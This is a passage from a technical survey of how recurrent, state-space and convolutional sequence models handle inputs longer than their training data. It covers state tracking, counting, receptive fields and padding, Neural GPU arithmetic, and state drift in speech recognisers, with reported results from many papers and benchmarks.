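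In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that S4 and Mamba probably cannot track the order of five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements. Anything that S4 or Mamba computes with a fixed number of layers can also be computed by a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each compute once, and longer inputs make this circuit wider but not deeper. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that tracking five objects needs circuits whose depth grows with the length of the input. If they are right, any S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers must fail on long enough sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown the same for transformers. Tracking chess moves is just as hard when each move gives only the starting and finishing squares.

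Five objects is where the difficulty starts. Rearrangements of four or fewer break down into steps of modular counting, which fixed-depth circuits can handle.

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction on three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first was addition modulo 60, the second used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and the third was an intermediate task in which order matters but a fixed-depth circuit is enough. They gave the models the correct state as a target at every step and recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each sequence length. A simple recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tried. On both tasks in which order matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as sequences grew. Theory does not predict their trouble with the intermediate task. Either these designs can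 represent less than fixed-depth circuits can, or training fails to find a solution that exists.

Merrill and colleagues trained separately for each length, so their experiment tests what a design can learn at a given length but does not test accuracy beyond the training length. They also tried IDS4, a dense linear model like the one Ebrahimi and colleagues tested. Its full matrix for each input can encode how that input changes every state of the automaton, and one layer of IDS4 did as well as the simple recurrent network.

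Grazzi and colleagues ran a related test with all 120 rearrangements. Swapping two objects is a reflection. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$,

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges the two entries of a vector. When every input was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range was accurate only slightly beyond the training length. Arbitrary rearrangements can require up to four swaps at once, more than one reflection can do, and no version of DeltaNet or Mamba got whole sequences right even at length 30. Spreading each rearrangement over four input tokens, so that the model had four steps for it, let the five-layer DeltaNet with the extended range work well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

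### The price in training speed

Modern models have restricted transitions because restricted transitions are quick to train. Two linear steps in a row combine into one step of the same form:

$$A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs before it knows the state, then combine the pairs in pairs, and so on. A run of 1,024 steps takes on the order of ten rounds. This shortcut does not work with tanh between the steps, because $\tanh(W \tanh(W h))$ does not reduce to a single tanh step.

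Full matrices allow the shortcut but require much more computation each time two transitions are combined. Combining two transitions takes 128 multiplications for a state of 128 cells that do not mix, but about 2.1 million for full 128 × 128 matrices using the ordinary method. Merrill and colleagues add that long products of full matrices may make gradients vanish or explode, though Mamba's products of single numbers carry some of the same risk.

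Products of reflections can carry out more rules than single reflections, but they take longer to compute. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a model whose transitions are products of enough DeltaNet matrices, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, can recognise any regular language. Computing time is proportional to the number of matrices in each product. DeltaNet uses one matrix per step, while rearranging five objects in a single step can take up to four. In the worst case, the proof also needs a number of layers that grows exponentially with the number of states.

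The extended range did little harm to ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues used it to train DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and training was stable. The models' prediction error was comparable to the original's on held-out text, though slightly higher, and was lower on code and mathematics.

### Counting

Some rules need a state that grows. A standard example is the set of strings $a^n b^n$, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with 100 states cannot recognise this set. Two different counts between zero and 100 a's must lead to the same state, and from there the automaton treats both inputs the same way, although they need different numbers of b's. A counter solves the task by adding 1 for each a, subtracting 1 for each b, and accepting if it ends at 0.

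Gers and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported that LSTMs did better on context-free language tasks than earlier recurrent networks, including some built specially for those tasks. To their knowledge, LSTMs were also the first recurrent networks to learn $a^n b^n c^n$, which takes two counters. According to cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, a later reproduction, the network had to predict after each symbol which symbols could legally come next. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found that some networks of Elman's simpler design also counted up and down and could copy and store their counts, sometimes in paths through the state space that were sensitive to small displacements.

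Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained why the LSTM has an advantage. With its forget and write gates both at 1 and the new content at +1 or −1, an LSTM memory cell goes up or down by exactly one, and nothing limits how high it can go. A GRU's state follows a different rule. It mixes the previous state, with weight $z_t$, and the proposed new state $\tilde h_t$, with weight $1 - z_t$. The two weights add up to 1, and $\tilde h_t$ comes from a tanh, so the state is always an average of numbers between −1 and 1. To count to 1,000, a GRU cell would have to fit 1,000 distinguishable values into that interval, which it could do only by holding its gates at precise intermediate settings. The tanh of a simple recurrent network imposes the same limit. Both designs can learn steps small enough to count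 as far as the training data require, but a longer count with steps of that size won't fit in the interval.

To see whether training finds the counter, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units to tell correct strings from incorrect ones:

| Strings | Largest $n$ in training | LSTM correct up to | Early GRU errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 100 | $n = 256$ | one b too many accepted for $n$ above 38 |
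| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | $n = 100$ | 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's accepted |

Plots of the LSTM's memory showed cells whose values rose and fell linearly, as a counter's should. The GRU's states showed no clear counter, and it made mistakes on inputs well within the range of lengths it was trained on.

The LSTM's counters eventually failed because they were slightly inaccurate. A gate approaches 1 without reaching it, so a cell might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b, in an example from Weiss and colleagues. After 50 of each, the cell would be half a count too high. Their trained network must have been much more accurate, since it worked for counts up to 256. Beyond that, it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted those with one extra b.

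A forget gate just below 1 causes a different error. If each step multiplies the old count by 0.999 and adds 1, the count after 1,000 steps is only 632, and it can never pass 1,000.

The training method affects how far a learned counter can count accurately. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber, 2002) replaces ordinary gradient descent with a Kalman filter method that needs more computation per step. An LSTM trained this way on only the strings $a^n b^n c^n$ with $n$ from 1 to 10 was correct for values of $n$ up to 1,000 and more.

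Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, compared old and new designs on several forms of counting, mostly training on sequences of 50 items and testing on up to 100. In one version, the model counted onwards from a given starting number, so training included the words for all numbers up to 100 but never more than 50 objects. In another, the model gave the count modulo 10, and in a selective version it counted how many times the current symbol had appeared so far.

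A one-layer LSTM generalised perfectly on all of them, and a one-layer simple recurrent network fell slightly short only on selective counting. S4, Mamba and RWKV, another recent recurrent design, did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect the cause is the restricted transitions that allow parallel training.

Transformers did well only with the right position encoding for each task. A four-layer transformer with rotary encoding scored 98.9% on counting from a given start but 11.8% on counting modulo 10, which it failed even at the training length. With sinusoidal encoding, the scores on the same two tasks were 48.6% and 100%. The rotary model also failed at counting from a given start when Chang and Bisk made the test sequences four times as long as the training ones.

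The simple recurrent network's success is consistent with the limit that Weiss and colleagues describe. A hundred values fit easily between −1 and 1, and a test at twice the training length does not show whether the network can keep counting or is about to run out of distinguishable values.

### An early comparison across fifteen tasks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested how well such theory predicts what trained networks do. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks rules by the memory they need. A finite automaton can carry out the rules at the bottom. Rules higher up need a stack, which gives access only to the last item stored, or a tape, which the machine can read and write anywhere.

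They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with sequences of up to 40 items, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Besides ordinary networks, they built recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Each score is the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten or more runs got right, so it indicates what a design can learn at its best. Guessing gives 20% on sorting, circular moves and the two arithmetic tasks, and 50% on the others. These nine tasks are representative:

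| Task | Memory needed | Simple recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Automaton | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Moves around a circle | Automaton | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Modular arithmetic | Automaton | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | Stack | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
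| Duplicating a string | Tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sorting | Tape | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Recurrent networks mostly succeeded on tasks within their theoretical limits. The LSTM's success at sorting is only an apparent exception, because a network can sort by counting how often each symbol occurs. Even with a tape, networks failed at binary multiplication because it takes more steps than they had. The failures at reversing and duplicating strings reflect a limit on how much a state can store, rather than on which rules the network can follow.

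Delétang and colleagues also found that the hidden states of a recurrent network that had learned parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last digit read. This matches the four-unit construction, although two states would have been enough. On some tasks they counted as solved, accuracy still declined slightly as inputs got longer. They attributed this to small numerical errors that build up from step to step, as in the LSTM's counters.

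### StateBench and the position in late 2026

Until recently, tests of state tracking in new architectures concentrated on the hardest case, rearranging five objects. Ai2's *StateBench*, which the research institute released in November 2026, separates four levels according to how the values of variables may change:

| Level | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set once | `let x = 4` |
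| Aperiodic | Overwrite with a new value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| Soluble | Update from the variable's own value | `x = x + 5` |
| General finite | Copy from another variable | swap `x` and `y` |

Parity is at the soluble level, and the five cups are at the general level. The four versions of a problem have the same number of variables and make changes at the same positions, so they differ only in the type of change.

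The technical report *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes models of 275 million parameters trained directly on these tasks. Training sequences had 8 to 256 assignments, and test sequences had up to 64,000, which is 250 times the training maximum. The recurrent model was Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an added gate that can shrink the whole state. The hybrid models combined Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers.

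Gated DeltaNet stayed perfect up to 64,000 assignments on the three easier levels, and the hybrids came close. On the general level, Gated DeltaNet was perfect at the training lengths. The version with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them got worse as soon as inputs exceeded it. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at the training lengths. With rotary encoding, they stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths, but without any position encoding, they got worse as soon as inputs were longer. On the general level, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

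Some transformers recover part of the advantage by repeating the same block of layers through the depth of the network rather than along the sequence. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that this helps with state tracking on longer inputs when positions and operations are suitably encoded. Accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

One result was unexpected. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues succeeded on the soluble level, which includes rules like parity that Grazzi and colleagues had proved out of reach. Their proof assumes that multiplication is exact, whereas computers round. Take the transition matrix and the two states

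$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 \\ 0.15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.11 \\ 0.16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are 0 and 1. Starting from $h$, exact arithmetic gives (0.1152, 0.1536) after the first step and every later step. If the computer rounds each product to two decimal places, $A$ turns $h$ into $h'$ and $h'$ back into $h$, so the state alternates between the two forever and can track parity.

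This depends on the cells mixing. In a model like Mamba, rounding cannot make a single cell with a non-negative multiplier reverse direction, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. It is unclear whether the trained models use rounding this way, and the technical report does not settle how much Gated DeltaNet can track without negative eigenvalues.

More of the earlier steps matter on the harder levels than on the easier ones. The technical report measures this as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 on the two easier levels and about 0.75 on the two harder ones. Within the general level, trained models did worse on more sensitive sequences. Real code includes both kinds, with Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, clustering at very low and very high sensitivity.

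Models trained on ordinary text did far worse than those trained on the tasks. Ai2 tested two models with 7 billion parameters, its own transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid whose Gated DeltaNet layers allow negative eigenvalues, along with several smaller models. The larger models did well on the easiest level and reached about 90% on the aperiodic one. On the general level, every model scored at chance at every length, even with the best of six text formats for that model. The hybrid's step can in principle carry out every rule in the benchmark, but the model had not learned to do so from text.

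Ai2 also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The models had to write out the final values instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on the two easier levels, but their accuracy on the two harder ones fell to chance when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

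## Convolutional models: a fixed window and the edges of the sequence

Each output of a convolutional network depends only on a limited stretch of input, called the receptive field. The network carries no hidden state forward, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do in an LSTM's counters. This makes convolutional networks unusually reliable on longer inputs when the evidence for each answer lies within the receptive field, but they can't use evidence outside it.

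### Shifting the input shifts the output

Take the width-three convolution $y_t = f(K_0 x_t + K_1 x_{t-1} + K_2 x_{t-2} + b)$ and delay its input by $s$ steps, so that $x'_t = x_{t-s}$. The new output is

$$y'_t = f(K_0 x_{t-s} + K_1 x_{t-s-1} + K_2 x_{t-s-2} + b) = y_{t-s}$$

which is the old output delayed by the same $s$ steps. This property, translation equivariance, follows from using the same kernel at every position. A stack of convolutions and per-step layers has it too, because each layer passes the shift on to the next.

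Suppose a convolutional network's receptive field covers 31 items. If the same 31 items end at position 50 in one sequence and at position 50,000 in another, the outputs at those positions are identical, even if no training sequence was longer than 100. The average accuracy per output therefore carries over to any length, provided the windows in longer sequences resemble those in training. Recurrent networks have no such guarantee, because the hidden state at position 50,000 can depend on everything before it.

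The same argument shows why this network cannot compute parity. Flipping the first digit of any string of more than 31 digits reverses the correct final answer but leaves the last 31 digits unchanged, so the network gives the same answer to both strings and is wrong on one of them. All the strings of any given length above 31 can be paired in this way, so the network's accuracy on them is exactly 50%, whatever weights it learns.

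### How far back a stack of layers reaches

Each ordinary layer of width three extends the receptive field by two steps, so $L$ layers cover $2L + 1$ items. Covering 100,000 would take 50,000 layers. Dilated convolutions reach further by skipping items. With dilation $d$, the three inputs to an output lie $d$ steps apart, at $t$, $t-d$ and $t-2d$, and the layer extends the receptive field by $2d$. If the dilation doubles from layer to layer, starting at 1, the receptive field is

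$$R = 1 + 2\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{L-1}) = 2^{L+1} - 1$$

Ten layers cover 2,047 items. Fifteen cover 65,535, so 100,000 takes sixteen, which cover 131,071.

With 128 channels in and out, each layer has 3 × 128 × 128 + 128 = 49,280 parameters, so ten layers have 492,800 and sixteen have 788,480. The ten-layer network can still run on 100,000 items without new weights, but each output depends only on the latest 2,047 items. The parameter count is therefore constant only for a fixed window. If every output has to depend on the whole input, the network needs one more layer each time the input length doubles, so the parameter count grows with the logarithm of the length.

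WaveNet (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), a network that generates sound one sample at a time, has a limited window. Its layers use dilations of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which together cover 1,024 samples, and then repeat the cycle. Each repetition adds only 1,023 more samples. Raw audio has at least 16,000 samples per second, so one cycle covers at most 64 milliseconds.

The WaveNet model of free-form speech had a receptive field of about 300 milliseconds, enough for the last two or three phonemes (the separate sounds of speech). It produced smooth, realistic-sounding speech with made-up words. A version that read out a given text had a window of 240 milliseconds and sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because intonation develops over a longer time. The problem went away when a separate model supplied the pitch. That model ran at only 200 steps per second, so the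 same number of steps covered a much longer time than in the speech model. For music, even with a window of several seconds, the genre, instruments and volume changed from second to second.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, tested convolutional networks on tasks commonly used to compare recurrent ones. They called their design a temporal convolutional network. Without its dilations and other modern additions, it is essentially the time-delay network of the 1980s with zeros added at the start to keep every layer as long as the input.

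One of their tests was copy memory. The network reads ten random digits from 1 to 8, a long run of zeros and a marker, and then has to reproduce the ten digits. The convolutional network got 100% of them right at every length tested. An LSTM of the same size fell below 20% accuracy before the gap reached 50 steps, and a GRU did so before it reached 200. Guessing gives 12.5%. The networks with a fixed window therefore remembered for longer on this task, although recurrent networks can in theory remember indefinitely.

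That result is little evidence about unseen lengths, since Bai and colleagues chose the kernel width and number of layers separately for each length to make the window large enough. For sequences of 1,020 items, their settings give a window of 3,571. When the gap is always the same, a network can also succeed by copying the item from 1,010 steps earlier. Because of equivariance, it would apply that rule at every position, so with a longer gap it would copy zeros. Bai and colleagues list the need for a larger window as a disadvantage when a network is moved to a task with longer dependencies.

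### Zeros at the edge reveal position

The equivariance argument assumes that the window lies entirely inside the sequence. Near the start there are not enough earlier items, and most software fills the gap with zeros. Suppose the input is a long run of 1s and each layer adds up the latest three values. The first layer outputs 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and the second outputs 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, 9 and so on. Although the input is the same everywhere, the second layer's first four outputs differ from each other and from all later ones, so each of those four values identifies its position in the sequence.

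In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), Islam, Jia and Bruce took networks already trained to classify photographs, froze the weights, and trained a single small convolution to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' internal values. The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, a deeper network. On completely black images, which contain no clues to position, the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.987. The same small convolution applied directly to photographs scored 0.012, but adding one ring of zeros around its input raised this to 0.274, and two rings raised it to 0.397.

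Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation to 0.381. The network had been trained with padding, so the remaining correlation doesn't show what an unpadded network would learn. Islam, Kowal and colleagues conclude in a later and larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), that zero padding drives the encoding of position and that networks without padding do not encode it.

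Taking the maximum over all positions does not necessarily remove information about position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network that perfectly classified the location of a patch using one convolutional layer followed by a maximum over the whole image. In a one-dimensional sequence, for example, a detector might respond one step after an event. If the event is the last item, the response would fall beyond the end of the sequence, where there is no output, so the maximum is 0 instead of 1.

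Position information can help. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to label image regions, it scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. However, these experiments used images of a fixed size, and the edges can cause problems on longer sequences. In a network that uses only current and earlier inputs, padding affects the first $R - 1$ outputs. If $R$ is 2,047 and no training sequence is longer than 1,000, more than half of every training window is padding. The first window without padding comes at position 2,047, so the network has never trained on one.

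A larger window therefore weakens the guarantee unless the training sequences grow with it. The guarantee is strongest when the training length $T$ is well above the window size $R$, because training then includes many full windows.

### Combining outputs across positions

Many tasks require one answer for the whole sequence, such as whether a recording contains a certain word. The network must then combine its outputs across positions, usually by taking the average, the sum or the maximum. All three work on sequences of any length, but a change in length affects each one differently.

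Suppose a detector outputs 1 at the event it is looking for and 0.002 everywhere else, and let $n$ be the length of the input:

| | $n = 100$, no event | $n = 100$, one event | $n = 1{,}000$, no event | $n = 1{,}000$, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Maximum | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |

A network trained at length 100 might learn to answer "yes" when the average is above 0.007. At length 1,000 the event raises the average only to 0.003, so the network misses it. A single event's effect on the average shrinks as $1/n$, much as each extra token takes a share of an attention layer's weighted average. If the network uses the sum instead, it might learn a threshold of 0.7. The event still adds about 1, but at length 1,000 the background alone adds up to 2.0, so the network answers "yes" to every recording. In both cases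 the convolution works correctly at every position, and the error comes from the fixed threshold applied afterwards.

The maximum gives the right answer at both lengths here, and the letter recogniser of Lang and colleagues used it on recordings far longer than its training sections. However, the maximum is more prone to false alarms on longer inputs. If the detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake at each position, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in an input of length $n$ is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 10% at length 100 and 63% at length 1,000.

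Whether to use an average or a sum depends on how the answer should change as the input grows. An average suits a proportion, such as the fraction of a recording that is speech, and a sum suits a count.

### A convolution applied as many times as the input is long

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which covers inputs of any length without extra parameters by reusing its layers. It writes the input into a grid with one column for each of the $n$ symbols and four cells of 24 numbers in each column. Two gated convolutional layers, which update the grid much as a GRU updates its state, then run $n$ times with the same weights. Each layer extends the receptive field by two columns on either side, because it computes a gate with one convolution and applies a second convolution to the gated grid. After $n$ rounds, every output can depend on the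 whole input.

Each layer has three kernels of 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 weights, so the two layers have 31,104 weights in total, whatever the input length. But the network updates $n$ columns $n$ times, so the amount of computation grows with $n^2$. Some problems need computation that grows faster than the input length. For example, no known method multiplies two long numbers with an amount of work proportional to their length.

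Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, written one after the other. They compared it with a recurrent network that had an added stack and with an LSTM that used attention and had about 200,000 parameters. The scores are percentages of test cases with every output bit correct:

| Task | Neural GPU | Recurrent with stack | LSTM with attention |
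|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication, 20 to 2,000 bits | 100 | not tested | 0 |

These are the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds. Usually only a few of the networks worked at 2,000 bits, though a significant fraction did well at 200.

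Kaiser and Sutskever found the network easier to train if they relaxed the weight sharing at first. They started with six separate sets of weights, used in rotation from round to round, and gradually forced them to become equal. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) compared this with sharing one set from the start, on 13 tasks with 15 random seeds each. Strict sharing made training harder but, if anything, made the learned rule more likely to hold at new lengths. With 128 numbers per cell, 77% of the runs with strict sharing learned the training data, compared with 99% of those with relaxed sharing. On longer test inputs, 62% of the strict runs succeeded, compared with 53% of the relaxed ones.

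### Long carries

In the same work, Neural GPUs that seemed to have learned arithmetic had learned only part of it. They added random 100-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through many digits in a row. In random binary numbers, a carry continues for $k$ places with probability $2^{-k}$. For 20 places this is about one in a million, and the networks typically failed on carries longer than that. In decimal the probability is $10^{-k}$, or one in a million for six places, and most networks became unreliable at about that length.

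Random tests of longer numbers rarely reveal this. In a random pair of 2,000-bit numbers, the longest carry usually runs for only about ten places, well within the range of 20-bit training examples. A test at 2,000 bits does check whether the network can add bits that are much further apart in the input (2,001 positions), but it hardly tests whether the network can carry further than it did in training.

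Price and colleagues added training examples with long carries, which could span at most 20 digits because the training numbers had 20 digits. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30. The team also trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition that differed only in their random seed, and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. This length was between seven and nine digits for 94% of the networks. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. The team roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

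Networks trained to multiply had similar failures. One network with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not when 99 zeros came before each 2. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Different networks failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them removed these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made the design far more dependable. Their version learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and every trained network had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. A network could still average below 1% error while failing on every long carry, as the earlier networks did.

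### Long kernels beyond the training length

A single convolution can also span the whole input if a small network generates its kernel, but the kernel values for distances longer than any in training are then untested. Qin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toeplitz Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They trained language models on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on lengths up to 14,336. A small network turned each distance $k$ into a kernel value, which they multiplied by $\lambda^k$ so that it faded with distance. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

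| $\lambda$ | Factor at distance 512 | Validation perplexity | Average perplexity, lengths 512 to 14,336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $4 \times 10^{-24}$ | 25.28 | 25.22 |
| 0.95 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 24.56 | 24.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 23.98 | 23.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 23.98 | 24.56 |
| 1 (no fading) | 1 | 24.03 | 672.72 |

In ordinary validation, the model without fading is almost as good as the best ones. It fails on longer texts because nothing in training constrained the values that the small network produces for distances above 511. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the fading factor drops below 1% after 459 tokens, so the unconstrained values have little effect within each layer. The model with fading works on longer texts because its kernel behaves like a fixed window, as do recurrent models that forget quickly. Its perplexity is stable at 14,336 tokens, so the extra text does no harm, but the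 model may not be using it.

Some models stretch the kernel to fit the input, which avoids distances not seen in training. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) introduces HyenaND, a version of Hyena for images, volumes and other grids. The network that generates its kernel receives positions rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a larger grid samples the same curve at more points. This suits a higher-resolution photograph, which shows the same scene in finer detail, but a longer text has more content rather than finer detail. The paper also proves a limit on how much the output can change when the input length differs from the training length. This limit loosens as the difference grows, and it does not guarantee that the output is correct.

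A stronger guarantee is possible when a formula fixes the kernels in advance and the model learns only how to combine them. *Provable Length Generalization in Sequence Prediction via Spectral Filtering* (2024) analyses such a method for predicting the output of certain linear systems. It compares a learner that uses only a short stretch of the past with the best predictor of the same kind that uses the whole past. Over $n$ steps, the learner's total extra error grows no faster than about $\sqrt{n}\log n$, so the average extra error per step shrinks towards zero. The result depends on assumptions about the system and does not cover learned kernels.

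In large models, developers have handled longer inputs by training on them. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which combines convolutions with five attention layers. A 7-billion-parameter version trained first on DNA sequences of 8,192 bases and then on longer ones, up to a million bases. The HyenaND work extended a one-billion-parameter DNA model from about 8,000 tokens to 16 million in stages, training at each new length. Its predictions at 16 million keep improving towards the end of the sequence, so the model uses distant context, but only at lengths on which it has trained. The original Hyena experiments do not test unseen lengths either, because Poli and colleagues trained a separate model for each sequence length in their recall task.

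## When longer inputs lead to unfamiliar hidden states

When a recurrent network processes a sequence longer than those it was trained on, the individual items usually resemble the training items, but the network may reach hidden states that never came up in training. It still applies the same step function to them. The gradual change in hidden states over a sequence is called state drift.

Even a single linear cell can reach unfamiliar hidden states on longer inputs. Suppose each step multiplies the state by 0.99 and adds 1. Starting from 0, the state is 39.5 after 50 steps and 99.3 after 500. If no training sequence is longer than 50 items, the layers that read this cell only receive values below 40 during training, but they receive values near 100 on a long input. With a multiplier of 0.9, the state levels off at 10 and has already reached 9.95 after 50 steps, so it barely changes on longer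 inputs. This second cell avoids the problem because it forgets quickly. After 50 steps it keeps about 0.5% of an old input, while the first cell keeps about 60%.

### Speech recognisers that drop words

This problem occurred on a large scale in speech recognition. A recurrent transducer reads audio frame by frame and outputs either a piece of a word or a blank, which tells it to move on to the next frame. Its encoder, a stack of LSTMs, processes the audio, and its prediction network, another LSTM, processes the text output so far. A small joint network combines the outputs of these two networks.

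Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*, trained a transducer with 120 million parameters on 56,000 hours of voice-search queries, whose median length was 4.8 seconds. They then tested it on much longer recordings. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken:

| Test recordings | Average length | Word error rate | Missing words alone |
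|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 7.6 seconds | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Synthesised audiobook passages | 66 seconds | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Call-centre conversations | 220 seconds | 58.0% | 52.2% |
| YouTube videos | 319 seconds | 69.1% | 65.4% |

Almost all the extra errors are missing words. The model output one blank after another while someone was speaking. The audiobook passages best isolate the effect of length, because a speech synthesiser read them all in the same clear voice.

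In training, the LSTM states were reset to zero before every utterance, so the model never learned to handle states that had built up over a minute of audio. Training on long recordings would have taken more memory than the hardware had, so Narayanan and colleagues changed the starting state instead. In one version, they drew it from a normal distribution. In the other, called random state passing, half of the training examples started from the final state of a different utterance, as if the two recordings had been joined. On the audiobook passages, drawing the starting state from a normal distribution cut the error from 49.0% to 30.8%, and state passing cut it to 16.2%. On YouTube videos, however, state passing only reduced it from 69.1% to 61.7%.

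YouTube audio also differs from voice search in noise, microphones and speaking style, which state passing does not address. Adding training data from three other sources, including YouTube, reduced the error to 12.0% on YouTube and 4.7% on the audiobooks without state passing, even though clips from each source still averaged only about four to six seconds. Varied short clips therefore helped more than realistic starting states, which suggests that the states a model can handle depend on how varied its training clips are, as well as how long they are. State passing still cut the error from 34.7% to 25.4% on call-centre recordings, a kind of audio missing from the larger training set.

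Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, traced the fault to the encoder. They trained a voice-search model for 50,000 steps, then compared training the whole model further with training only one part and freezing the rest. By step 300,000, the error on audiobook passages was 45.1% when they kept training the whole model, 48.7% when they trained only the encoder, and 14.0% when they trained only the prediction network. The whole model kept improving on voice search as it trained, so the encoder was getting better at short utterances and worse at long ones.

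They saw the same thing in a model trained on YouTube clips of at most 15.36 seconds. They gave it the first 10 to 29 seconds of one video and recorded how likely it was to output a blank in the first five steps, when nobody was speaking. This model's encoder reads the audio in both directions, so the length of the clip could affect even those steps. After 50,000 training steps, the probability hardly depended on clip length. After 200,000, it varied widely, especially for clips longer than 15 seconds, about the length of the longest training clips.

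Together, state passing, weight noise and masking parts of the audio cut the voice-search model's error on YouTube videos from 67.0% to 25.3%. Masking alone cut it to 52.9%, and adding state passing to masking cut it to 27.3%, so state passing helped far more with masking than it had by itself.

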